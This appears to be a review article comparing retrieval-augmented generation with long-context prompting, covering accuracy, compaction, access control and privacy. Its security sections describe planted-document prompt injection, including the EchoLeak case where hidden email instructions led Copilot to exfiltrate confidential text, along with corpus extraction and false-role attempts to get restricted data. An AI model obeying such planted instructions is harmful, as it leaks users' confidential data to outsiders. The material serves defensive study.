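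GPT-5's 60% accuracy also exceeds its 28% complete coverage, so it answered at least 32% of the questions correctly without all the marked facts. Some facts may not have been necessary, and some answers may have come from training or guesswork. Accuracy can therefore be higher than the share of answers the prompt fully supports. Citations were poor even when all the evidence was present. With the long prompt, GPT-5 gave a correct answer and cited every gold line for only 28% of questions.

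### A matched comparison on scientific papers

For a fairer comparison, Banerjee and colleagues built QASPER-MP from questions about research papers on language processing. The long prompt contained the paper each question was about and ten others, and the search picked three paragraphs from the same eleven papers. To make the task realistic, they rewrote each question to identify its paper only by an author's name or two or three words of the title. GPT-5 graded the answers 0, 0.5 or 1.

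Of the 50 questions in this pilot, 38 could be answered from the right paper. The table gives the average grades on those 38 and the share each model refused to answer. For retrieval, it shows the higher-scoring of two layouts, a plain list of paragraphs or a list that also included each paper's title and abstract.

| Model | Grade, eleven papers | Grade, best retrieval | Refused, eleven papers | Refused, best retrieval |
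|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 13% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 13% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 | 16% | 32% |

All five models did better with the eleven papers. With the plain list of paragraphs, they refused to answer 24% to 40% of the time. Refusing made sense when the search had missed the right paper, because the prompt had nothing useful in it. Refusals also made retrieval look better in the overall average, since the other 12 questions had no answer in the paper and refusing was correct. GPT-5's overall grade was higher with retrieval, at 0.55 compared with 0.48.

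A difference of 0.05 on 38 questions amounts to about two answers, so GPT-5's result alone is weak evidence. But the pattern held for three open-weight models (which anyone can download) on a larger sample with 150 answerable questions. With the eleven whole papers, their grades were 0.07 to 0.24 higher, and they refused 7% to 12% of answerable questions, compared with 21% to 33% with the plain list.

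Three paragraphs is very little text, though, and part of the deficit was avoidable. The search had indexed each paragraph without its paper's title, so a title cue in the question often matched nothing. Banerjee and colleagues added the titles before embedding and retrieved ten paragraphs from the full set of about 280 papers. Complete coverage rose from 43.5% to 61.0%, and grades rose by 0.03 to 0.13 for the five models tested. Those models still scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower than with the eleven papers, but the long prompt again had the advantage of a preselected pool.

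### When longer prompts lower accuracy

So far, long prompts have mostly performed better than short ones. The argument for short prompts is that the text surrounding the evidence can make a model reason worse, even when the evidence is in the prompt.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of prompt length by putting the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. They separately asked the model to recite the problem, to check that it could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell, though by less, when they replaced the essays with blank spaces. Even when they hid the filler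 from the model, leaving only the distance between evidence and question, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points for two small models on every task.

Larger models' scores mostly fell less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and 7 on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 on the mathematics. But a Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems.

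Du and colleagues reversed much of the loss by having the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model has to read everything first to select the excerpts, so this method shortens the final prompt without withholding any text from the model.

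Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the explanation. In Liu's experiment, a prompt contains one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to supply the number. When neutral text filled the rest of the prompt, a small 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 96% to 100% right at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When other sentences about secret codes filled the same space, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the same item a different code.

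The likely cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens in its prompt. The evidence receives the share

a* = e^s* / (e^s* + Σ e^sⱼ)

where s* is the evidence's score, the sⱼ are the scores of everything else, and the weights e^s add up over all tokens. Suppose the evidence has a weight of 1,000. A thousand unrelated tokens with a weight of 0.1 each add only 100, and the evidence keeps 91% of the attention. Two near-copies with a weight of 1,000 each cut its share to 32%. In Liu's measurements, this share predicted the models' errors far better than length did. The small Qwen model coped until the share fell to about 0.35 and then failed quickly.

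Liu also found that hiding the filler doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it leaves a gap in the token positions that didn't occur in the model's training. At 32,000 tokens, hidden filler lowered the Qwen model's score by 46 points, while the same filler left visible didn't lower it at all. But Liu's main evidence comes from one artificial lookup task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Long runs of blank space also made multiple-choice answers worse in Liu's tests, so length may still matter when a question requires reasoning.

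If competition between statements is the main problem, shortening the prompt doesn't necessarily remove it. Retrieval selects the text most similar to the question, and that text is likely to include rival statements. For the pump question, clause 4.2 and the notice give different warranty periods for the same part. A model that receives both has to work out that the notice is newer, whether they are among five chunks or 5,000 documents.

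Models released since Du and colleagues' tests still lose accuracy in long prompts, though how much depends heavily on the task. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents. All did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, with a median loss of 10.4 points, and most became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't contain. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and they made least use of evidence in the middle of the prompt. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models do well at 128,000 tokens on easier tasks, but their scores fall sharply as the tasks get harder. *LEAPS* (2026), which tested 30 models including GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, found that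 longer inputs made models worse at keeping track of changing facts and at learning patterns.

### Compaction and repeated search

Compaction also keeps prompts short, but without a search engine choosing the text. When the context reaches a set limit, the model writes a brief account of what it still needs, and a new conversation continues from that account. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested this on six benchmarks of long tasks, such as repairing software, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Scores with compaction differed from those with the full history by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT 5.6 Sol.

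The losses were most consistent on FRAMES, where both models lost between 1.3 and 3.7 points at every limit. Its multi-hop questions draw on two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Some open-weight models lost far more on other tasks. With a 16,000-token limit, Qwen 3 Coder Next's score on a set of software repairs fell from 53.0% to 3.6%.

The cost savings are less certain than the accuracy results. With the 16,000-token limit, the cost of the same repairs at list prices fell from $420 to $313 for Opus but rose from $168 to $203 for GPT 5.6 Sol, which produced more output and reused less cached text. Belcak and colleagues report larger savings, but these depend on their estimate of what providers could charge for shorter contexts.

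Compaction differs from retrieval because the model reads the material before anything is dropped, so it can judge what matters with the text in view, but it has already been exposed to that text. With retrieval, the model never sees most of the text and receives the rest in its original wording.

In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) tested a system that compacts conversations into short facts and searches those. They compared it with retrieval from the original transcripts on 1,985 questions. On four of the five question types, the facts gave 71.4% correct answers and the transcripts 64.6%, with 34% fewer tokens retrieved for the facts. Most of the accuracy advantage came from questions about time, because the system had already turned phrases like "two weekends ago" into dates. On the fifth type, where answers often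 depended on wording, the facts did 14.6 points worse. For example, when a speaker called a novel gripping, the system recorded only that the speaker had read it. Over all five types, the facts led by 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

Compaction can lose much more than this. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit reduced conversations of about 101,600 tokens to an average of 2,909 tokens of facts and retrieved 20 facts per question. GPT-5-mini answered 49.0% of questions correctly from the facts and 82.4% from the full conversations. After about ten questions about the same conversation, using the facts cost less than using the full conversation, even with caching.

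Belcak and colleagues also tested long documents. The model received the documents as files, searched them for words and phrases, and read short passages around the matches. It rarely filled its context, so it rarely needed to compact anything. This is lexical retrieval, except that the model chooses the search terms and can search again after seeing the results.

Searching again would help with the pump question, because a model that had found clause 4.2 could search for "clause 4.2" and find the notice. On 100 questions about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens, repeated search raised Opus 4.5's score from 65% to 84% and GPT 5.6 Sol's from 82% to 83%. Belcak and colleagues report larger gains on RULER, an artificial benchmark, but its inputs of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens exceed Opus 4.5's window of 200,000, so Opus could not have read them whole.

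### Which models gain from which prompts

*Route Before Retrieve* (2026), a paper on choosing between retrieval and long context, summarises earlier comparisons as showing that weaker models rely more on retrieval, while stronger ones such as GPT-5 do better with the long context. The results below fit that pattern only partly. One comes from *LongR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason over long inputs, which tested the small model Qwen3-8B with a single round of retrieval added.

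| Source and material | Model | Short prompt | Correct, short | Correct, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues, machine manuals | GPT-5.4 nano | One search | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Hamilton and colleagues, machine manuals | GPT-5.4 mini | One search | 67.3% | 75.9% |
| *LongR*, LongBench v2 | Qwen3-8B | One search | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Belcak and colleagues, LongBench v2 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Repeated search | 72.6% | 70.8% |
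| Belcak and colleagues, document sets | Claude Opus 4.5 | Repeated search | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Belcak and colleagues, document sets | GPT 5.6 Sol | Repeated search | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, conversations | GPT-5-mini | Extracted facts | 49.0% | 82.4% |

The rule fits the results for GPT 5.6 Sol, which handled the whole document sets well and gained almost nothing from searching them, and for the older Opus 4.5, which gained 19 points from searching. It also fits GPT-OSS-120B, which answered only 48.2% of the questions when Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave it the full conversations, but scored 81.7% on another test with conversations of about 16,000 tokens. It does not fit GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model in the table, which gained nearly 7 points from a prompt of almost 250,000 tokens.

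Some of the conflict comes from differences between the questions. One search can be enough for a question with a single gold passage, but it often fails when the evidence is scattered, as the 19% figure on MultiHop-RAG showed. The amount of text retrieved also matters. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for answers without citations, Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% with ten chunks and 68% with 200, which matched its score with the long prompt. The 200 chunks came to about 51,000 tokens, almost as many as the long prompt but only 4% of the 1.2 million in the corpus. A comparison that limits retrieval to three paragraphs or ten chunks therefore tests the effect of that limit as well as retrieval itself.

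Corpus size limits all of these comparisons, because a whole collection can be tested only if it fits in the prompt. The manuals came to about 248,000 tokens, and Banerjee and colleagues had to preselect a subset of the news articles. For a corpus like the pump maker's, the practical choice is how much text to retrieve, and the scores for whole collections are of little help in making it.

### Retrieving first and loading more when needed

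A system can also start with a short prompt and use a long one only for the questions that need it. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes one such method, Self-Route, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024. The program first gives the model the top-k chunks and asks whether they are enough to answer the question. If the model outputs yes, it answers from those chunks. Otherwise, the program sends the full set of passages.

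If r is the cost of a retrieval prompt, w the cost of a whole-collection prompt and f the share of questions that reach the second step, then

average cost = r + f × w

At Hamilton and colleagues' prices, if 20% of questions reach the second step (f = 20%), a question costs about 2.8 cents on average, less than a quarter of the price of always sending the manuals. The method saves money unless more than 96% of questions reach that step. Caching the manuals lowers this threshold to about 63%, although a prompt that is needed only occasionally may not stay in the cache.

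The possible gain in accuracy is large. In Hamilton and colleagues' 324 pairs, at least one of the two approaches gave a correct answer 81.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the whole manuals alone. No real system would reach 81.5%, since it would have to pick the correct answer every time only one approach gave it. Self-Route chooses between the approaches based only on whether the model rates the retrieved chunks as sufficient.

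That opinion is most useful when the search fails completely. On QASPER-MP, for example, many refusals came from prompts without the right paper, and each could have triggered a longer prompt. It is less dependable when the search finds only part of the evidence, as it did for 63% of the MultiHop-RAG questions. The pump engineer's prompt has a cause for the error code and a warranty period for the part, so a model could easily judge it sufficient and not request more text. Experiments that remove the needed passage can measure how often models detect such gaps.

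The decision to send the whole collection doesn't have to depend on noticing a gap in the excerpts. Hamilton and colleagues suggest sending it when a question seems to need several passages or when the collection is small. *Route Before Retrieve* proposes choosing between excerpts and the whole collection before any search, which avoids a failed first attempt but gives up any information from the search results that could have guided the choice.

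The second step also has to load text that helps. The pump maker can't send its whole corpus, so it would have to send more chunks, the complete documents that the first chunks came from, or the results of another search. The complete warranty terms would not help, because the notice is a separate document. Retrieving twenty chunks or running a second search for "clause 4.2" might find the notice. Either would show the model more of the firm's text, and the access filter would have to check the additions as it checked the first five chunks.

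## Security studies and incidents on what retrieval keeps out of the prompt

Retrieval leaves most of the corpus out of the prompt for each of the pump engineer's questions, but how well this protects confidential text depends on who can read the prompts and how many there are.

### Who can see a retrieved passage

When a passage enters the prompt, it goes to the company that runs the model, unless the firm hosts the model itself. The firm's own software often logs the prompt, and the provider may keep a copy too. The user sees whatever the model repeats. If the model can use tools, such as one that sends emails, it may pass the text to people outside the firm. The passage can also stay in the prompt for later questions in the same conversation, and *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) warns that systems may carry it forward without checking the user's permissions again.

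Retrieval limits what the answering model sees, but other parts of the system receive far more. If the pump maker uses an outside embedding service, that service receives all 40 million tokens. Anthropic's method of adding context to chunks also sends every document to a language model. The stored embeddings are sensitive too, because an attacker who obtains them can train a model to turn them back into text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, cites a test of such an attack in which encrypting the embeddings lowered the overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a 100-point scale. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, also counts users' questions as data that can leak, since users type confidential details into them.

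In computer security, the principle of least privilege limits each user to the resources their role requires. Data protection law has a similar principle, data minimisation. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Sending five chunks instead of 50,000 helps with this, but a top-k search doesn't test whether each chunk is necessary. It returns five even if the question needs only one, and the index holds everyone's data whether or not a search ever returns it. A decision about a person based on half of their file may also use too little data to be "adequate".

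### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the engineer may read 2,500 of the 50,000 chunks, or 5%. If the access filter runs before the search, the program

1. identifies the engineer from the login, never from anything in the prompt;
2. looks up which groups the engineer belongs to;
3. restricts the search to chunks that those groups may read; and
4. ranks only those chunks and puts the top five in the prompt.

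If the filter runs after the search, the program ranks all 50,000 chunks, takes the best few and discards those the engineer isn't allowed to see. This is easier to build, but it may leave too few results. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the top 25 chunks will include an average of 1.25 that the engineer is allowed to read. About 28% of the time they will include none (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28), and the filter will have caused a retrieval miss.

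Fetching more candidates helps. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many more from an inflation factor:

λ = (chunks in the index) / (chunks in the index that the user may read)

For the engineer, λ is 20, so the search needs about 100 candidates to end up with five. It would need about 5,000 for a user with access to one chunk in a thousand.

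Arceo and Narsing measured this loss in a synthetic test that fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and filtered them afterwards. Recall@5 was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. No forbidden text got through the filter at any size, so a system that had lost nearly all its useful results would still have passed a security test. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports no difference in recall between filtering before and after the search. Its search fetched 20 items and there were only eight distractors, so the filter never ran out of candidates.

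In the same experiment, forbidden items entered 82% of 100,000 prompts when no filter was used. Filtering before ranking kept all forbidden items out and also raised recall@5 by about 30 percentage points, presumably because this freed places for permitted ones.

There is strong evidence that some form of filtering is needed to protect confidentiality. Arceo and Narsing set up three imaginary departments with 100 documents each and had users from one department ask about another's documents. Adding a filter cut the share of these questions that retrieved text the user had no right to see from 98% to 100% down to zero. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a process in which the model alone took several seconds.

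Filtering only after the search is riskier, because forbidden text has already left the database and a single bug can let it through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this method "insufficient alone". Liu and colleagues cite a measurement in which the method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that even when the filter removes every forbidden result, users of some popular databases can infer hidden records from response times or relevance scores.

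Filtering first can fail in large systems that use an approximate index. If the user may read only a few of the chunks, removing the rest can break the links that the search follows to the right ones. A separate index for each role avoids this but stores shared documents many times. Han and colleagues group chunks by who may read them and duplicate only the groups where this speeds up searches most, within a storage limit set by the operator. They also found that one shared index with filtering afterwards is more efficient when a user may read most of the corpus. The best method therefore depends on how much of the corpus typical users may read.

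### When the permissions are wrong

To filter quickly, many systems copy each document's permissions onto its chunks in the index. When someone leaves a project or a document changes status, the filter applies the old permissions until a program updates every affected chunk. In the meantime, someone who has lost access to the board memo may still be able to retrieve it, and service staff may not see the warranty notice if it was a confidential draft when the system indexed it. The delay depends on the design. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports an average of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its embedding in a test system, whereas a firm that copies permissions once a night can be a day behind.

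Deleting a document raises the same problem. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), an embedding that searches no longer return may remain in the index's storage and backups, so the operator has to keep a list of withdrawn items and apply it whenever a backup is restored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, adds that the document's influence survives in saved prompts and summaries.

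Programmers can also forget the filter. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that a model with n tools and m protected tables has up to n × m places where someone must remember to add the rule. With 10 tools and 30 tables, that is 300. Each omission exposes data without an error message, so it can go unnoticed for as long as a retrieval miss. In a simulation of such bugs in *Beyond Similarity Search*, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked data, and none did once the database itself enforced the rule.

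A filter can work perfectly and still expose a document that its owner has shared too widely. If the board memo is in a folder open to all staff, the filter will correctly admit it. Before the firm had RAG, hardly anyone would have come across the memo, but now when an employee asks an ordinary question about sensor failures, the search ranks it near the top. This kind of exposure doesn't require an attacker. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, cites a November 2024 news report that customers of the company's Copilot assistant had found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

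### Telling the model what not to reveal

A developer could put the rules in the prompt instead of filtering, and rely on the model to apply them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a model a database's structure, a user's permissions and a question. The model had to write a database query or refuse. Each database had four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables, so a program could check every decision.

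On one set of databases, GPT-4o-mini allowed 29.2% of the requests it should have refused. When a second model checked each query against the permissions, this fell to 13.8%. Longer policies made every approach worse. With the second model checking, the F1 score for refusals, which combines missed and mistaken refusals, fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones. A small model trained on permission decisions scored 0.93 on familiar kinds of database but only 0.66 on a different collection.

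Newer models do better, though not reliably. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) includes a small test of rules that restrict users to certain rows of a table, such as one region's records. DeepSeek-Coder had a violation rate of 50.3%, compared with 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrongly refused 9.9% of the time. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents can tell from context what they are authorised to access. In one group of 12 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86.1% of runs, while three other models passed between 31% and 67%. No run in this group caused substantive harm.

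In those tests the model decided whether to fetch data. Two other studies tested whether a model would withhold restricted data already in its prompt. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, used medical and administrative records that mixed permitted and restricted fields. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had users pretend to hold a more senior role. Both teams compared giving the model no rules, giving it rules in the prompt, and adjusting its internal activations to suppress restricted content. The table shows how often the protection failed.

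| Test | Model | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, restricted fields | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, restricted fields | Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false roles | Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false roles | Qwen3 8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false roles | Gemma 7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

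These are small models, and current large ones would probably follow the rules more often. But a low failure rate still isn't enough against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. When the text isn't in the prompt, no amount of rewording can make the model copy it from there. (The model could still know the fact from training, and a user could still get it if the access filter failed.)

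Telling the model not to reveal the memo can protect it only from the engineer. The provider still receives the text, and the logs still record it. Sun and colleagues present their method as an addition to access control and offer no formal guarantee.

The user's own permissions may not be enough to decide what to withhold. Bhatt and colleagues consider an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Alice may read the firm's revenue figures but Bob may not, so the reply can leak figures that are safe to show Alice. Checking the draft for secrets is unreliable because a model can disguise a figure as something harmless, such as a date. They propose limiting the prompt to passages that all participants may read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to an exception. If Bob works for another company, this rule excludes nearly all of the firm's documents, including ones that Alice would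 have been willing to use in her reply.

### How small exposures add up

Suppose each query shows the model 10 random chunks from a corpus of 100,000, or 0.01% of it. A given chunk has a 99.99% chance of not appearing each time, so after n queries the expected share of the corpus that has appeared at least once is

share seen = 1 − (1 − 10/100,000)^n

| Queries | Share of the corpus seen |
|---|---|
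| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The pump maker also retrieves 0.01% of its corpus per question (five chunks out of 50,000), so the table applies to it. If its staff ask 500 questions a day, they reach 10,000 in 20 working days. By then, the provider, which receives every prompt, could have seen most of the corpus. An engineer who asks ten questions a day would have seen at most about 2% of it.

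Support staff ask about the same few faults again and again, so their questions reveal less of the corpus than the formula predicts for random ones. Someone trying to copy the corpus looks for questions that return new chunks. If no chunk ever came up twice, 10,000 queries would reveal the whole corpus. *ALDEN* (2026), a paper on extraction attacks, therefore counts an attacker's gains as the union of the chunks recovered over all queries.

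An access filter caps the number of chunks one account can collect, at 2,500 for the engineer. A query limit only slows the collection. The firm would get a better warning by counting the different chunks each account has received than by counting queries, since an engineer who asks the same question 50 times learns little from the repeats.

### Extraction, membership inference and the price of defences

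Attackers can recover a large part of a corpus by asking questions, even when the system has defences. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) reports extraction rates of 50.7% to 96.3% against such systems. Its attack worked without access to the system's internals and needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier attacks to recover half of a corpus.

A common defence is to stop the model from quoting its sources word for word. Liu and colleagues tested this on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three hidden facts to recover from each. Without protection, the models copied runs of 20 tokens in 64% to 89% of cases under ordinary retrieval. A guard that blanked out any eight-word sequence found in the source reduced this to zero. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B. The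 replies also identified the exact source document 42.5% of the time. Protecting the wording may be enough for a publisher, but a paraphrase can still reveal private facts such as a patient's diagnosis.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to find out whether a particular document is in the corpus. The document's presence alone can be revealing, for example if the corpus contains an addiction clinic's records. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is there. Better retrieval makes this easier, because the system is more likely to find the document and so reveal its presence.

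Many defences work by making retrieval or answers less precise, and so they lower quality as well. Liu and colleagues collected these results from other papers:

| Defence | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping passages outside a set distance from the question | Less copying of source text | Answer score (ROUGE-L) fell from 0.39 to 0.13 |
| Replacing names and other identifying details | Leakage rates of 0.17 for medical conversations and 0.33 for company emails remained | Up to 35% lower recall |
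| Building the index with a differential privacy guarantee | Accuracy of membership inference fell from 70.2% to 53.6% | 2.6% lower task accuracy |
| Hiding the route a search takes through the index | Links recovered by an observer fell from 18.3% to 6.8% | Lower recall |

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what the system reveals. In its simplest form, adding or removing a document may change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Liu and colleagues describe a system that answers hundreds of queries with ε at about 10. That is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. To maintain it, the system gives each document a privacy budget and permanently stops retrieving it once the budget runs out. The most useful documents would tend to disappear first, so the design causes a retrieval miss on every later question that needs one of them.

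The research probably makes defences look better than they are. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 report that their defence improves protection, but 51 allow the attacker only one query and 11 allow several queries that adapt to the replies. Only 16 consider an authorised user as the attacker. Authorised users are the main threat to a company that sells access to a database, because its customers are allowed to search the collection but not to copy it.

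### Planted documents and EchoLeak

Anyone who can add a document to the corpus can influence the prompt without changing the model or the user's question. This may be an employee, a customer whose emails the firm indexes, or the owner of a web page the system collects. A planted document can contain false information or instructions that the model treats as the user's. It can also displace genuine evidence. If clause 4.2 ranks fourth and the prompt has room for five chunks, two planted chunks that rank higher push the clause to sixth and out of the prompt.

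In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send the employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it send confidential text from its prompt to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

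An ordinary access filter would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read both the outsider's email and the confidential files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes more generally that checking a user's identity before the search doesn't protect against instructions in documents the user is allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues' proposed rule would help if the system treated the sender of a retrieved email as a participant. A simpler measure is to remove the model's ability to send data out whenever its prompt contains text from outsiders.

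Screening documents before they enter the corpus has received little attention. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies and found 42 attacks that work mainly by planting content, but only four defences that work mainly at that stage. Most defences act later, by looking for retrieved passages that seem out of place or by combining answers from several passages so that no single one decides the result. Attackers can get around the search for out-of-place passages by writing text that resembles the rest of the corpus.

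Both approaches could also reject genuine documents. The pump maker's notice looks much like a planted document because it is short, shares few words with the other passages and contradicts the official warranty terms. A defence that relies on the majority of passages would follow clause 4.2 instead. The text alone may not distinguish the notice from a forgery, so the system needs a record of where each document came from and who approved it.

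## Experiments that remove the needed passage

When a prompt lacks a passage that the question needs, the cause makes no difference to the model. It still has to respond, and it can do so in several ways:

- It answers correctly from memory, because the missing fact was in its training data.
- It answers correctly by inference or guesswork from the passages it did receive.
- It abstains.
- It answers wrongly.
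- It presents part of the answer as the whole, for example by listing three of the five parts that a warranty covers.

A silent error is a wrong or partial answer with no warning to the reader. To measure how often models make such errors, researchers withhold or replace the evidence for questions with known answers, then grade the responses.

Studies differ in how they grade correct answers that a model gives from memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades them as correct. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) counts them as violations when the corpus doesn't contain the answer, because a system that answers from memory is likely to do so even when its memory is wrong.

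### What counts as sufficient context

Joren and colleagues define the passages supplied with a question as sufficient context if some answer is plausible given the information in them. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the plausible answer may be false if the passages are wrong or out of date. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence that mentions Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

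The pump engineer's prompt meets this definition, because it supports a plausible answer even though the search missed the notice.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93.0% of them. Checking whether the passages contained the known answer matched 80.9%, but a live system can't run this check because it doesn't know the answer in advance.

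They then had Gemini rate 500 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that chains two to four simple questions into one. Gemini rated 55.4% as lacking sufficient context, which is surprising because the questions came from MuSiQue's answerable subset and each came with 20 passages. Gemini may be stricter than the benchmark's creators, or it may make more mistakes on chained questions than on the 115 labelled cases, which came from other datasets.

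When the passages did not provide sufficient context, leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes it could guess because the question had only two possible answers. In other cases the passages contained part of the needed information and the model filled in the rest from training. For example, one question depended on which role a film's actress had played in an earlier television series, and the passages named the actresses but not their earlier roles.

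Joren and colleagues conclude that models without sufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain, especially on multi-hop questions. Their hand-labelled cases don't fit that pattern. On the 52 cases without sufficient context, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly. The table gives the number of cases, starting with the model that made the fewest errors:

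| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| Gemma 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |

### Counting silent errors

If every wrong answer is silent, then

silent-error rate = (share of questions with insufficient context) × (share of those answered wrongly)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions lack sufficient context and a model answers 40% of those wrongly. That makes 80 silent errors, or 8% of all questions. Halving either the number of questions that lack sufficient context or the share of them answered wrongly would prevent 40 of these errors.

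In the hand-labelled set, 45.2% of the questions lacked sufficient context. The silent-error rate was therefore about 18% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 7% for GPT-4o, though Joren and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers with sufficient context and eight without it, so better retrieval would have prevented at most half of its errors.

The formula misses errors like the one in the pump example, because the context there counts as sufficient. It also misses partial answers if graders don't mark them as wrong. In Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025), a response that answers only part of a question can even count as an abstention.

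### How retrieval changes abstention

In Joren and colleagues' tests, adding passages made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But the rates include questions that retrieval made answerable. Gemini's 100% came from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and 77.4% of the FreshQA prompts had sufficient context once passages were added. Much of the fall was therefore probably appropriate.

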